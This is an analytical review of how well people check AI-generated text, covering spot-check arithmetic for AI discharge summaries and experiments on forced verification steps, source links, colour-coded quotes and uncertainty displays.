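Finding omissions requires starting from the record, splitting it into facts, and deciding which ones the draft should have included. This is much harder than checking the draft's claims, because a good summary leaves out most of the record. Lin and colleagues' detector takes a similar approach. Suppose the doctor's draft had 5.6 omissions, the average in their test, in addition to its two false claims. If she opened all 20 links and noticed 80% of the false claims but none of the omissions, she would catch an average of 1.6 of the 7.6 problems, or about 21%.

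### What spot checks catch

Leaving omissions aside, it is possible to work out how many of the two false claims each control would catch. Suppose the interface picks five of the 20 claims at random. That leaves 15 unchecked. The chance that the stenosis claim is one of them is 15/20, and if it is, the chance that the rheumatology claim is among the other 14 is 14/19. So

chance of including at least one error = 1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) = 45%

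The doctor also has to notice an error when she sees it. Suppose she notices 80% of the errors she opens. The five claims include exactly one error 39.5% of the time and both errors 5.3% of the time. When they include both, she has a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance of noticing at least one. Her overall chance of catching at least one error is therefore 0.395 × 0.8 + 0.053 × 0.96 = 37%. If she opens all 20 claims, that chance rises to 96%, and she catches both errors 64% of the time.

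A good automatic checker would do nearly as well by flagging five claims. If it flags each error with a probability of 0.9, she catches each error with a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If catching one error is independent of catching the other, she catches at least one 1 − 0.28² = 92% of the time and both 0.72² = 52% of the time.

That checker is hypothetical. The last two rows of this table use the error rates that Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured, as if they also held for a discharge summary:

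| Claims the doctor opens | Average number opened | Catches at least one error | Catches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at random | 5 | 37% | 3% |
| All of them | 20 | 96% | 64% |
| Five flagged by the hypothetical checker | 5 | 92% | 52% |
| Those that the language model rejects | about 2 | 76% | 26% |
| Those that the strict checker does not certify | about 13 | 91% | 48% |

Neither real method matches the hypothetical one. The strict checker catches nearly as much but makes her open about 13 claims. The language model is more practical because it catches at least one of the two errors twice as often as five random checks do, and it requires fewer than half as many checks. But it usually misses one or both errors.

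These figures are probably optimistic. They come from numbers in research papers, where human annotators agreed on whether a claim had support 98% of the time, and clinical text is much less clear-cut. The two checks are also probably not independent, because an error that gets past the software will often look right to the doctor. And she may not sustain her 80% through a long day of gates.

Random checks do little to protect an individual patient, but they can measure how reliable the drafts are. Five checks are far too few for that. Suppose the doctor checks five random claims from a long run of drafts and all five are right. If the true error rate were r, the chance of five clean checks would be (1 − r)⁵. This falls to 5% when r is 45%, so at 95% confidence she can't rule out an error rate as high as 45%. (The match with the 45% above is a coincidence.) If she would miss a fifth of the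 errors, the highest error rate she can't rule out rises to 56%.

A doctor would have to check 149 claims and find no errors to rule out an error rate above 2% with 95% confidence, even if she never misses an error. One doctor won't do that for one summary, but a hospital that collected five checks from each of 30 summaries would have 150. Spot checks are therefore more useful to the hospital for assessing its AI system than to the doctor for assessing a single draft.

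### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a claim is wrong, s the chance that the doctor notices if it is, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, an error gets through only if she misses it, so the expected loss is p × (1 − s) × L. The difference is what the check saves, and the check pays when

p × s × L > c

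If 2% of claims are wrong, the person checking notices 80% of errors, and each check costs $2, checking is worth it only when the loss from acting on a wrong claim (L) is more than $2 ÷ (0.02 × 0.8) = $125. A wrong dose of a blood thinner could easily cost more than that, but a wrong arrival time probably wouldn't.

At $120 an hour, a one-minute check by a doctor costs $2, but a minute may be too short. The clinicians in *VeriFact* spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, with three people labelling each one, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement. A check of that length costs nearly $5, which raises the break-even loss to about $300. A link straight to the right passage should make checking cheaper, which is the best argument for building the matching software well even if nobody is forced to use it.

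An automatic checker changes p, the probability that a claim is wrong. If the hypothetical checker flags five claims that contain 1.8 of the two errors on average, 36% of the flagged claims are wrong, and checking one is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about $7. Only 1.3% of the other 15 claims are wrong, so checking one of those is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than about $188. A doctor who trusts the checker therefore has good reason to skip more of the unflagged claims, including any error the checker missed.

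The condition leaves out the possibility that she may check a claim that was right and wrongly change it. The expected loss from that belongs on the same side as c.

So far L is everyone's loss combined, but the person who checks usually bears little of it. Suppose an error would cost $1,000 in total, of which the doctor would bear $50 in extra work and embarrassment. A check saves an expected $16 overall, but she gets only 80 cents of that and spends $2 of her time. If she considered only herself, she would skip the check, and the patient would bear almost all the risk. The same applies to a lawyer and a client. Most doctors care what happens to their patients, and a lawsuit could cost them far more than $50, so their real incentive to check is stronger than in this example. But it will usually still be smaller than the check's full benefit, which is the main economic case for making a check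 compulsory.

But forcing people to check may also lower s. If a doctor who only wants to get past the gate notices 10% of errors instead of 80%, the check saves $2 instead of $16. Her hurried click costs less than $2, so the gate might still be worth having, though most of its benefit would be lost.

### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

If people weigh drawbacks and benefits in roughly this way, they should check AI answers more carefully when mistakes have worse consequences for them, and less carefully when they are short of time. Shaw and Nave (2026) tested both predictions in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

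Participants solved puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

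In another experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They had not simply become more suspicious, because they also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Discrimination, the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, was about 35 points in this group and about 8 in the control group.

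The result fits the cost-benefit account, but it doesn't show which part of the treatment worked, because Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together. The money increased what participants lost by being wrong. The feedback showed them that the chatbot was wrong about half the time, which would raise their estimate of p. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that money has some effect on its own. Its participants requested AI advice less often and overrode it more when they had money at stake. But AI advice made them much less willing to admit that they didn't know, whatever the stakes.

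Time pressure made people less likely to correct a chatbot's wrong answers, but no more likely to follow them. In an experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some of them 30 seconds per puzzle. These people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit. An analysis that pooled the experiments covered the cases in which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. Under time pressure, the share of these cases in which people rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%. The share in which they rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%.

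In terms of the formula, the time limit seems to have lowered s more than it discouraged people from questioning the answer. Shaw and Nave report more surrender under time pressure, but they appear to compare surrender with correct overruling, so a fall in correct overruling alone could produce that result. An earlier experiment, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), did find that people relied more on wrong advice when they were hurried. Either way, a gate that makes a busy doctor open the scan report doesn't give her time to think about it.

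Other results fit less well with the idea that people weigh the risks sensibly. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as they saw more wrong answers. Without feedback, they don't seem to have noticed how high p was. The formula is therefore more useful for deciding which checks to require than for predicting which ones people will make on their own.

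Solving a puzzle also differs from opening a source, because participants had no evidence to look up and had to work out the answer themselves. The stakes were also small. The most important difference for a hospital is how often the AI was wrong. Feedback helped when it showed participants that a chatbot was wrong half the time. A doctor whose AI drafts are 98% right would mostly get feedback that the draft was fine, which could teach her to stop checking.

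## Experiments that require a step before accepting

An evidence gate would be easy to test. Researchers could show everyone the same AI answers, some of them wrong, and require a random half of the participants to open the source before accepting each answer. Opening it would be optional for the other half. The researchers would then compare how many right and wrong answers each half accepted. If each person saw one wrong answer and the gate cut acceptance of wrong answers from 60% to 45%, a study with about 170 people in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

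No published experiment seems to have required people to look at a source before accepting an AI's claim. Researchers have instead made people wait for the AI's advice, ask for it, commit to an answer before seeing it, give reasons for accepting it, or answer questions about it. These experiments are the best evidence of what such a requirement might achieve, but they are only loosely comparable because people can complete most of these steps without looking at a source.

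### The nearest experiment to a gate

The closest experiment is *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), which gave 477 people an AI assistant that spread misinformation. Each participant had no verification feature, only a cue about verification, an optional feature, or a required one. Those who acted on the feature found the assistant's information less credible. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) adds that taking the verification action also lowered trust in the assistant.

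This is mildly encouraging for gates. But lower trust isn't the same as lower acceptance, as the academics who let known inaccuracies pass showed. The assistant was also meant to mislead, so the experiment couldn't measure whether people could tell accurate claims from false ones. If the forced step had made people suspicious of everything, credibility would also have fallen.

Suggesting a check seems to do less than requiring one. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at once to see how much each one affects people's choices. Cues to verify did not make people more likely to do so, and Knor and colleagues warn that such cues may make people less critical. People were more likely to verify when they already doubted the information, but a compulsory step would at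 least reach those who have no doubts.

Some existing experiments would need only a small change to test a required checking step. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants decided whether to rely on an AI fact-checker's verdict and could click on two pieces of evidence "if you want to". The experiment would have tested a required step if a random half of participants had been made to click on both pieces before deciding.

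### Where cognitive forcing came from

Medicine and aviation used cognitive forcing long before chatbots existed, in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs", when a doctor stops to reconsider a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI-assisted decisions in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. They tested three forcing designs, which showed the AI's suggestion only after a delay, only on request, or only after the person had made an initial decision. They compared these with two ordinary designs that gave a suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with no AI at all.

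Requiring a step before accepting the AI's answer reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary designs. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who built on this work, say users often found such designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose an interface based on user ratings would therefore tend to choose one that leads people to accept more AI errors.

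All three designs control when people see the AI's advice, which may help them form their own view first. A gate at the moment of signing comes later, when the user has already read the advice and may be looking for confirmation. The 2021 result therefore supports slowing people down in general, but it is weak evidence for such a gate.

Later researchers moved the required step closer to the moment when people accept the AI's output. They also had people review longer text instead of judging a single recommendation, a task much closer to the doctor's problem.

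### Making people write down a reason

The strongest result comes from an experiment in a data science course at an American university, reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four were deliberately flawed: one cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew a wrong conclusion from possible results, and one proposed an unsuitable structure.

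The main comparison involved 129 students. Sixty-five accepted or rejected each suggestion individually. The other 64 also had to write a brief reason for every decision. Both groups saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination | 16 points | 45 points |
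| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median decision time, all other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

Discrimination rose by 29 points, and 24 of those came from people accepting fewer flawed suggestions. Acceptance fell for each of the four kinds of flaw. The 5-point rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could easily be chance. The total gain is about the same as what Shaw and Nave got by combining money with immediate feedback.

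Both groups decided on each suggestion individually, so comparing them shows only the effect of also requiring a written reason. A third group, of 62 students, was meant to show how individual decisions compare with approving the whole list. These students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, much as in commercial writing tools. But a configuration error stopped anyone who chose "some" from selecting more than one suggestion, so only the initial choice is usable. In that group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to decide on each suggestion individually.

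Tao and colleagues conclude that having to give a reason makes people deliberate and that extra clicks don't. If they are right, a claim-level spot check in which the doctor only has to press "matches" may do very little. But the evidence about clicks is much weaker than the evidence about reasons. The groups were so small that the figures are compatible with individual decisions reducing wholesale acceptance by 18 points or raising it by 15. The figures also don't show how many flawed suggestions the more selective students accepted.

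### Better decisions with little checking

Many of the written reasons were shallow. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others relied on a general rule, such as "more evidence is always good", without considering the quality of the evidence in question. Some students gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for every flawed suggestion.

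Even when students correctly rejected a suggestion, their reasons often had little to do with its flaw. Of those who rejected the suggestion with the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Twenty-four said the theory contradicted their proposal or was irrelevant to it, and 18 of them gave no other reason. Those 18 would presumably have rejected a real theory on the same grounds. A few students did try to check the theory. One wrote that it "cannot be verified and the journal name itself sounds fabricated".

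The students made much better decisions, although few reported comparing a suggestion with outside evidence. The forced step seems to have worked mainly by making them think about what they already knew. This would help the doctor notice a dose that no patient should receive. It would help less with the stenosis claim, because "severe" and "moderate" are equally plausible until she looks at the scan.

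The experiment is also limited as evidence about gates, because a gate would not have caught three of the four flaws. Opening a source can expose an invented reference, but not a bad structure, and it would rarely settle whether a dataset suits a student's proposal.

The experiment can't show exactly why requiring a reason worked. Writing a reason takes time, and students might have done as well if they had spent that time on something else that kept the suggestions in front of them. Being asked for reasons may also have hinted that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues reply that a mere hint would have made students reject sound suggestions too, which they didn't. That is a fair argument that general suspicion isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the effect of extra time.

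The result may also not generalize, because half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see. The work was ungraded, so students had little reason to try hard, and grading might have made the effect larger. The study did not measure whether the revised proposals were better.

Tao and colleagues cite a report that university instructors in Australia already require students to keep a "decision log" with 50 to 75 words of justification for each AI output, considerably more than the brief reasons in the experiment. The only earlier study that Tao and colleagues know of also had students log justifications, but as part of a larger course of teaching, so nobody can tell how much the justifications contributed.

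### Asking questions about the AI's plan

Many AI tools now show a step-by-step plan before they produce a document. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether asking people questions about the plan would make them better at spotting mistakes in it. In their online experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had prepared for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts for those tasks followed the faulty plans.

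Before their final judgement, people in one group had to choose a step and identify what the AI system had assumed. Another group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a control group only pressed "Proceed". The questions had no right or wrong answers. Participants then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers counted anyone who accepted a faulty plan or draft as overreliant.

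Ghosh and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered that question overrelied significantly less than people who answered the what-if question, even after correction for multiple comparisons. But none of the three groups with questions differed significantly from the control group. The what-if group overrelied the most of all, so the significant difference may partly reflect an increase in overreliance caused by the what-if question.

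The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw figures. But in a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of correct feedback were 0.45 times the control group's. This analysis covers accuracy on all the tasks, including those without errors. The main text doesn't explain the reversal.

The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in that analysis. The analysis also contradicts the raw figures by implying that people did better on tasks with errors than on tasks without. If the coding was reversed, the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of correct feedback (1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.2), but otherwise it lowered them. The experiment shouldn't count for much in either direction until someone settles how the outcome was coded.

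Uneven dropout may also have biased the results. The researchers assigned people to groups in rotation, but 60 people finished the study in the control group and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the groups started out equal, at least a quarter of the assumptions group dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more patient than average. The questions can't fully explain the dropouts, since 59 people finished in the group that answered both sets of questions.

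The 12 interviews that accompanied the experiment may be more useful to designers. While answering the questions, people often went back to the source document, including some who had barely looked at it before. A well-chosen question might prompt someone to open the source even if the button isn't locked. But these people were thinking aloud with a researcher on the call, so they probably took more care than they would have alone.

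Participants rated the combination of both questions as the most helpful, although it did not significantly improve their judgements. As in the 2021 experiment, users' ratings were a poor guide to which design helped them.

### Showing the evidence before the answer

Some fact-checking tools give a verdict first and let the user check the evidence afterwards. An evidence-first tool shows the evidence, makes the user record a judgement, and only then reveals the verdict. This resembles a gate more than requiring a written reason does, because the evidence appears before the user can get the answer. But as Trattner points out, recording an initial judgement doesn't prove that the user read the evidence.

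Trattner reports some results of an experiment that randomly assigned 552 US adults to practise on ten health claims with an answer-first AI system, an evidence-first one or sources. After a median of eight days, 474 came back and judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI answer.

The evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group, and may have done slightly worse. Its odds of a correct judgement were 0.79 times those of the answer-first group (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00). The result is inconclusive about whether the order matters, because the researchers also couldn't rule out a difference of five percentage points or more. About one in seven participants never came back, and every group had some practice, so the experiment can't show whether anybody learned anything.

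The experiment also can't show whether seeing the evidence first helps people catch an AI system's mistakes, because the system it used never made any. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading anything would have got every claim right. The experiment tested whether people learn to judge claims by themselves, which matters to a hospital worried about its doctors losing their skills. But a gate could stop errors in today's summaries without teaching anyone anything.

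### Do forced steps make people reject good advice too?

A common objection to forced steps is that they discourage people from using AI output. Someone who has to write a paragraph to accept a suggestion may reject it to save effort. The control would then make the tool less useful without helping people tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

The experiments give this objection little support. Tao and colleagues made students write a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so rejecting was no easier than accepting, and students did not accept fewer sound suggestions. Designers should do the same, because a tired doctor who must open a source to accept a claim, but can delete it with no extra step, has a reason to delete it.

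In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the control group was the most likely to reject error-free output, though the differences between groups were not significant. After practising with the always-correct AI system, Trattner's evidence-first group got 92.1% of claims right with its help, compared with 88.6% in the answer-first group. He gives no statistical test of that difference, but it doesn't suggest that having to judge the evidence first made people reject good answers.

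But these experiments are too small to rule out a meaningful drop in acceptance of correct claims. Suppose requiring a written reason had the same effect on the doctor as on the students and reduced her acceptance of wrong claims by 24 percentage points. On average, she would accept 0.48 fewer of the two wrong claims in her draft. But if her acceptance of the 18 correct claims fell by only 2.7 points, she would also accept about 0.48 fewer of those. Tao and colleagues' data can't rule out a drop that small.

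Wrongly rejecting a correct claim usually does less harm than acting on a wrong one, so the control could still be worth having. But the example shows why experiments in which half the output is wrong make forced steps look safer than they are. When nearly all the output is right, people can reject many more correct claims by mistake.

### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues found that requiring a step before accepting an AI's answer helped people with a high "need for cognition" (those who like to think hard) more than it helped others. This is a problem because people who dislike effort are probably the most likely to accept an answer without reading it.

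Knowledge may matter as much as motivation. Some of the students who recognised the invented theory drew on what they knew about learning theory. Tao and colleagues worry that requiring students to give reasons will mostly help well-prepared students and so widen the gap between them and weaker ones. They couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous and they hadn't measured what students knew beforehand.

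Ghosh and colleagues found that participants who were more familiar with generative AI, or who scored higher for open-minded thinking, were less likely to change their rating of a draft after the forced step. These participants may have thought harder before their first rating, or they may have been more stubborn. A changed rating isn't necessarily a better one, so this finding is weak evidence about who benefits.

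Gates and written reasons might help different people. Writing a reason makes people use what they already know, whereas a gate shows them new information, so there is good reason to expect gates to be more useful to people with less knowledge, as long as they can understand the source. For example, a junior doctor who can't tell from memory whether the stenosis is severe can still read "moderate" on a scan report. But no experiment has tested this, and a junior doctor might equally well fail to see why a passage matters.

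### What a forced step costs in time

In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who didn't accept everything took a median of about 15 seconds per suggestion when they didn't have to write a reason and 37 seconds when they did. This suggests that the requirement added roughly 22 seconds per suggestion.

At an extra 22 seconds per claim, requiring a reason for all 20 claims in the doctor's draft would add more than seven minutes. That is over twice what the AI drafts saved in the Stanford pilot, so using the draft would take longer than having no draft. At $120 an hour, 22 seconds cost about 73 cents. If 2% of claims are wrong and the requirement stops another 24% of those, it saves money only when acting on a wrong claim would cost more than about $153.

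Requiring reasons for only four claims would take about a minute and a half. If the software picked the claims at random, on average they would include 0.4 of the summary's two errors, and requiring reasons would stop about 0.1 more errors per summary than a simple accept-or-reject decision. If it picked four high-risk claims that included both errors, requiring reasons would stop about 0.5 more. The choice of claims therefore makes about a fivefold difference and is as important as the decision to ask for reasons.

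These estimates assume that a doctor checking facts behaves like a student judging advice about an essay, and that the time and the benefit stay the same with practice. The students wrote reasons for eight suggestions in one class, whereas a hospital doctor would see the same box every day and could soon learn to just type "agree".

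## Experiments that show or mark the evidence for each claim

Forced steps take time, and many people dislike them. Designers can instead leave checking optional but make it easier by putting links or passages next to an answer or marking the claims that look doubtful.

When an interface shows or marks the evidence for each claim, how often people open sources, their trust, their reliance and their accuracy don't always change together. In one experiment below, people trusted the AI less but kept just as much of its text.

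### Links next to the answer

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight hard questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared the answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

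| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones.

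Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. Links without an explanation cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by 6. The 6-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was, so links did more than make people suspicious of every answer.

If the rates in the table held however accurate the AI was, though, people would get the most answers right with links alone only when the AI was right less than 57% of the time. Above that, they would do better with links and an explanation, because they would reject fewer correct answers.

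### Does a link work as evidence or as a badge?

Participants opened at least one link in 318 of the 1,232 cases (25.8%) where links were available. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time. These results raise the question of how links could reduce overreliance if most people never opened them.

Links can help people find errors if they read the linked page, but the presence of links can also make an answer look well supported. People who had links but left them closed accepted 75.8% of wrong answers, slightly fewer than the 80.5% accepted by people who had no links. If links only made answers look well supported, people who left them closed should have accepted more. People who clicked accepted 63.0%.

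These comparisons are weak because participants chose whether to click, and those who didn't may have included people who already knew the answer. Still, links probably helped some people who never opened them. On questions where the AI was wrong, links raised accuracy from 19.5% to 27.4%. If the whole gain came from the quarter of cases with a click, the people who clicked would have gotten only about 5% of those questions right without links, which seems unlikely. Kim and colleagues suggest that links may have encouraged people to think more carefully.

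The badge effect is clearer in how people felt about their answers. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links reduced mistakes but also raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although 68% of those answers were still wrong. Links also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%.

These results all came from experiments with good links. Many AI citations lead to pages that don't support the claim, and Kim and colleagues warn that poor-quality links might make answers look more trustworthy without helping anyone check them.

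Even people who opened a good link accepted 63% of the wrong answers, though they spent about a minute longer on the question.

### Putting the evidence in the same window

A link takes people away from what they are doing. Among Kim and colleagues' participants, 61% never opened a link and only 15% opened one every time they could. In *Show me the evidence*, the 208 participants could instead reveal two documents in boxes beside the AI's verdict on a claim. Sixty-four per cent opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

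The easier access probably explains some of this difference, but the tasks also differed. Participants had to decide whether to use a fact-checker's verdict or do more research, which encourages people to look at the evidence. In pilot sessions that asked only whether the claim was true, people often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. Being watched can affect how often people check sources as much as the interface does. In a small study that Kim and colleagues ran before their experiment, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the rate of clicking on sources was 63.8%.

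Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a difference of about 38 percentage points. Every group had the evidence, so we can't attribute this difference to it. Participants' alternative to using a verdict was to "do more research", not to reject it, so those who chose more research hadn't necessarily found an error.

The results suggest that opening more documents doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. Among participants who saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also got a written explanation. Yet people without an explanation used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 32.1% and 39.5% in the other groups. This may be partly because the explanations quoted or summarised the documents, so people could read the important passages without opening them.

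People who read evidence can also judge it by how it is presented. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format or language. They relied most often on whether it contained statistics.

A panel that shows the scan report beside the discharge summary would therefore probably get the doctor to open the report more often than a link would, but it may not make her better at noticing the word "moderate".

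### Matching each claim to its evidence

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a more detailed tool for researchers who ask an AI system questions about scientific papers. Before anyone asks a question, a language model lists the claims in every paragraph of the papers. The software then links each claim to the sentences in the paper closest to it in meaning.

When a user asks PaperTrail a question, one model writes the answer and another splits it into claims. The software picks out the claims in the papers that bear on the question, and a model matches them to claims in the answer with the same meaning. If the user clicks on a claim in the answer, the matching claim from the papers appears at the side with its evidence. PaperTrail is also one of the few designs that address omissions. The side panel lists, in red, the relevant claims that the answer left out,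 and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary citation interface for another. In the ordinary interface, clicking a highlighted sentence showed the source text. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word AI draft about four papers on Mars exploration.

Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with the ordinary interface, averaging 3.68 and 4.22 out of 7 (p = .015). They relied on the AI's text about equally with both, scoring 0.75 and 0.73 (p = .313) on a scale where 1 means leaving the draft unchanged. Their confidence in their edits and in the final text also didn't differ significantly.

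Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that making people more cautious isn't enough to change what they do. They attribute this to the time limit, the cluttered screen and software that took around 90 seconds to answer a question. One participant "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

That may well be right, but the reliance score is a poor measure of checking. It records how much of the wording people changed, so correcting one wrong word in a 300-word draft barely changes the score. One participant asked the system questions to check its accuracy but made no edits, which was scored as complete reliance. The tool also marked claims in the AI's chat answers, while the score measured changes to a separate draft. Someone who noticed an omission in a chat answer still had to work out whether the draft left out the same thing.

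The fall in trust is ambiguous too, because some participants may have been annoyed rather than sceptical. Participants also rated PaperTrail as less usable, and those who rated it lowest for usability tended to trust the AI least. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, including some who had rushed through without using the tools. This is reasonable for testing an interface, but it leaves out some of the people a verification control most needs to reach.

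### Colour-coded quotes

A much simpler kind of mark had the opposite effect on trust. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 film-makers, journalists and other creative professionals to develop climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from a collection of 162 documents. Each person used two versions of the assistant for 20 minutes apiece. In both, a numbered badge after a quote opened the source document. One version also underlined every quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely its wording matched the source, and clicking on the quote opened the document at that passage.

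| Average per person | Badges only | Badges and coloured underlines | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers over badges or underlines | 3.5 | 21.4 | < .001 |
| Source documents opened | 1.8 | 2.6 | .256 |
| Openings shorter than 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | .040 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | .036 |

Xu and colleagues describe the sixfold rise in hovers as a substantial increase in verification, but most of the rise came from underlines, which only the second version had. Underlines accounted for 525 of that version's 555 hovers. The other 30 were on badges, which both versions had. That is about 1.2 badge hovers per person, compared with 3.5 in the first version.

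The rise in openings could easily be chance, though there are some hints of a real effect. With the underlines, 17 of the 26 people opened at least one source, compared with 11 without them. Short openings also became more common, which may be a good sign, because a link that jumps straight to the passage lets people confirm a quote in a few seconds.

The researchers checked all 84 quotes that the software had rated as medium or low confidence and found that 79 were wrong, so a yellow or red line was almost always a good reason to check. The AI had invented 37 of the quotes, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six.

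But the researchers didn't check the other 1,256 quotes, so we can't tell how many errors the software missed. If 1% of the unchecked quotes were wrong, the warnings covered 86% of all the wrong quotes, but if 5% were wrong, they covered only 56%. Quotes were marked green only if they closely matched the source, so probably few of them were invented. A real quote can still mislead if it is outdated or out of context, and one participant complained about outdated sources.

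The second version also added the colours, the jump to the exact passage and a three-dimensional map of the documents all at once, though only six people clicked on the map. The experiment therefore can't show whether the colours or the jump made the difference. It also didn't measure how many wrong quotes ended up in people's stories, so the second version's effect on accuracy is unknown.

Trust fell with PaperTrail and rose with the coloured quotes, possibly because PaperTrail showed people more red. It shows a red card for every relevant claim that an answer leaves out, and a short answer leaves out a lot. About 94% of the coloured quotes got a green line. People may have judged the AI by the overall colour of the screen. If so, neither change in trust shows that they got better at telling right claims from wrong ones.

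### Marking how unsure the AI is

The previous marks compare the AI's words with a source, but an interface can also show how unsure the AI is of its answer, which requires no source. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested this on 192 people without medical jobs, who answered eight difficult medical questions using AI answers that were wrong half the time. They could open the AI's links or search the web, and the software logged both.

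One group saw no uncertainty. Another saw a bar showing the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a figure for each (the paper calls this relation-level uncertainty). The last group saw words shaded in red. The shading came from the probability that the model had given to each token, a word or part of a word, as it wrote:

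uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

If the model gave a one-token word a probability of 80%, the word would therefore show an uncertainty of 20%. This figure partly measures uncertainty about wording. If the model splits its probability between "roughly" and "about", whichever word it uses will be marked as uncertain even if the fact is right.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right |
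|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A figure for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No display significantly changed how many questions people got right. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% compared with 67.4%), by about the same amount whether its answer was correct or wrong. People who saw the shading didn't check significantly less. Perhaps the unshaded words reassured them.

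The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group with no uncertainty display. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%. The search figures are consistent, but the size of the fall in link clicks is doubtful. The paper elsewhere gives the diagram group's rates as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average to 31.8%.

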